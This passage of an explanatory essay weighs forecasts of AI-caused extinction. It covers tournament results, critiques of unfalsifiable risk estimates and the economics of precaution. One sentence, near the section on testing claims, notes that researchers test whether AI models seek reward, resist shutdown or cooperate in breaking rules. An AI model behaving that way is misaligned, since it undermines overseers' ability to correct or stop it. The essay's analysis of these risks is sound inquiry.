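Nobody can forecast the year 2450, as participants on both sides said. But their answers show that "sceptic" is a misleading word for the less worried group. Several of the sceptics called a 1% risk high, and one thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance.

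### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The percentages below are the chances the groups had given to the results AI later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

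| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each question, the experts had given the actual result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters had. All four results happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they are perhaps only as strong as evidence from a single question, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

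It also concerns the speed of AI progress rather than the danger. Speed matters to the argument because many sceptics thought 2100 was too soon for AI to threaten humanity. But they had already allowed for very capable AI by then, and said that seeing AI solve new mathematical problems would raise their median estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The experts' advantage disappears over the full set of settled questions, where they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on carbon capture.

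The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. However, 38 questions may be too few to reveal a link. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and a simple rule that nothing will change did at least as well as the typical individual participant. The same rule would predict with complete confidence that humans will still exist in 2100, but its accuracy on these questions is no reason to trust that prediction.

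The next large group of questions has a 2030 deadline. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) exists.

Forecasters have updated their timelines since 2022. In June 2026 the institute published results from its standing panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the median date for highly capable AI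 was 2032 in April 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026).

Experts and superforecasters now give almost the same date for powerful AI, although in the tournament the superforecasters had expected slower progress. The panels and questions differ, so this doesn't prove that either group changed its mind. Agreement on the date also doesn't settle whether powerful AI would kill anyone. In 2023 the concerned and sceptical groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100 but very different chances of extinction.

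### Can anyone check a 10% risk of extinction?

Some critics think it is a mistake to estimate the risk at all. The computing professor Hussein Abbass told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's are "absolutely unscientific", Gulf News reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. The CNN story, carried by Scripps News in September 2026, compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Progress towards Mars can be checked, for example by finding out whether his company has a lander, but there is no similar list of things to check for extinction.

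Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most detailed version of this criticism in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to get a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, but a technology that would be unlike any before it has no similar cases to count. A physicist can calculate some risks from a well-tested theory, but nobody has a well-tested theory of how AI might cause extinction. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on a guess makes it look more reliable than it is. They accept that good forecasters have a track record on ordinary questions, but don't think it carries over to rare, unprecedented events.

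The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a pessimist thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in each decade, and an optimist thinks the chance is 0.1%. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. The pessimist had given this result a probability of 0.90 and the optimist 0.999. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one view over the other, is

0.999 / 0.90 = 1.11.

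An onlooker who initially gave each view a 50% chance of being right should now give the optimist's view about 53%. If nothing else changed, the onlooker would become 95% sure of that view after about 280 years of survival. If humanity died out, the evidence would favour the pessimist's view by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to learn from it.

People normally check probabilities by collecting many of them. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. The tournament's estimates can't be checked this way because there is only one humanity. With 100 separate humanities, the estimates would be easy to test. If the AI specialists' 3% were correct, about three humanities would die out, and there would be only a 5% chance that all 100 survived. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were correct, that chance would be 68%.

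*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 proposal from researchers who worked on the tournament, called for a new kind of forecasting tournament to deal with this difficulty. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions that closed within two years. In one large project with superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days.

Cruxes partly answer Khlaaf, because they commit people in advance to changing their estimates. Yael would lower her estimate from 22.9% to 19.4% if AI hadn't shown certain dangerous abilities by 2030. Such a small change makes her view only slightly testable, and the sceptics' view is hardly more testable, since they would stay near 1% even after two deadly AI disasters. Khlaaf's standard applies much better to parts of the argument than to the final number, because researchers can test whether models seek reward, resist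 shutdown or cooperate in breaking rules, and several have done so.

The lack of a scientific basis is just as much of a problem for low estimates. By the end of the 2023 study, one sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Anyone that confident has to allow for the chance that they have misunderstood the problem. If the chance of such a mistake is one in a thousand, and the true risk in that case is 1%, that alone adds one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out a mistake so firmly about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

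### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even without a good estimate of the risk. A government that refuses to consider any probability, and so takes no precautions, has in effect treated the risk as too small to matter. Abbass dismissed the percentages but still said that governments should act.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. The article criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. It claims only that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to be certain that the risk was negligible, not that the risk is high. This argument supports investigating the danger, but it can't show how much to spend on preventing it.

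A rough estimate can sometimes be enough for that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a precaution would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and that a government values each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $1 million. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, the precaution saves 3.1 million lives on average, worth $3.1 trillion. If the AI specialists' 3% is right, it saves nearly 25 million, worth about $25 trillion. A research programme that cost $100 billion would be worth far more than it cost under either estimate. A long halt to AI development that cost $10 trillion would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 1.2%, so the case for it depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

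Growiec and Prettner, two economists, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction after AI takes over. They find that large spending on safety is justified even if the risk is low, and that it might be better not to build such AI at all if the planner couldn't eliminate the risk. If people's welfare could grow without limit, building it could be the better choice because the possible gains might outweigh the risk of extinction, but spending on safety would still be justified.

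But these calculations also depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk, and that number is no better supported than the estimate of the risk itself. Nobody knows whether a given research programme would reduce the risk by a tenth, by a thousandth or not at all, and a badly designed measure might increase it. Multiplying by billions of lives also makes almost any cost look acceptable, however small and doubtful the probability, so the same reasoning could justify enormous spending against a one-in-a-billion danger.

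Narayanan and Kapoor add a political objection. They argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. Xing made a similar point to CNN, saying that loose talk about superintelligence is fine in conversation or debate but laws need measurable evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies would pass that test, since it also protects against thieves and hostile governments. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would not, because its benefits depend almost entirely on the risk being real.
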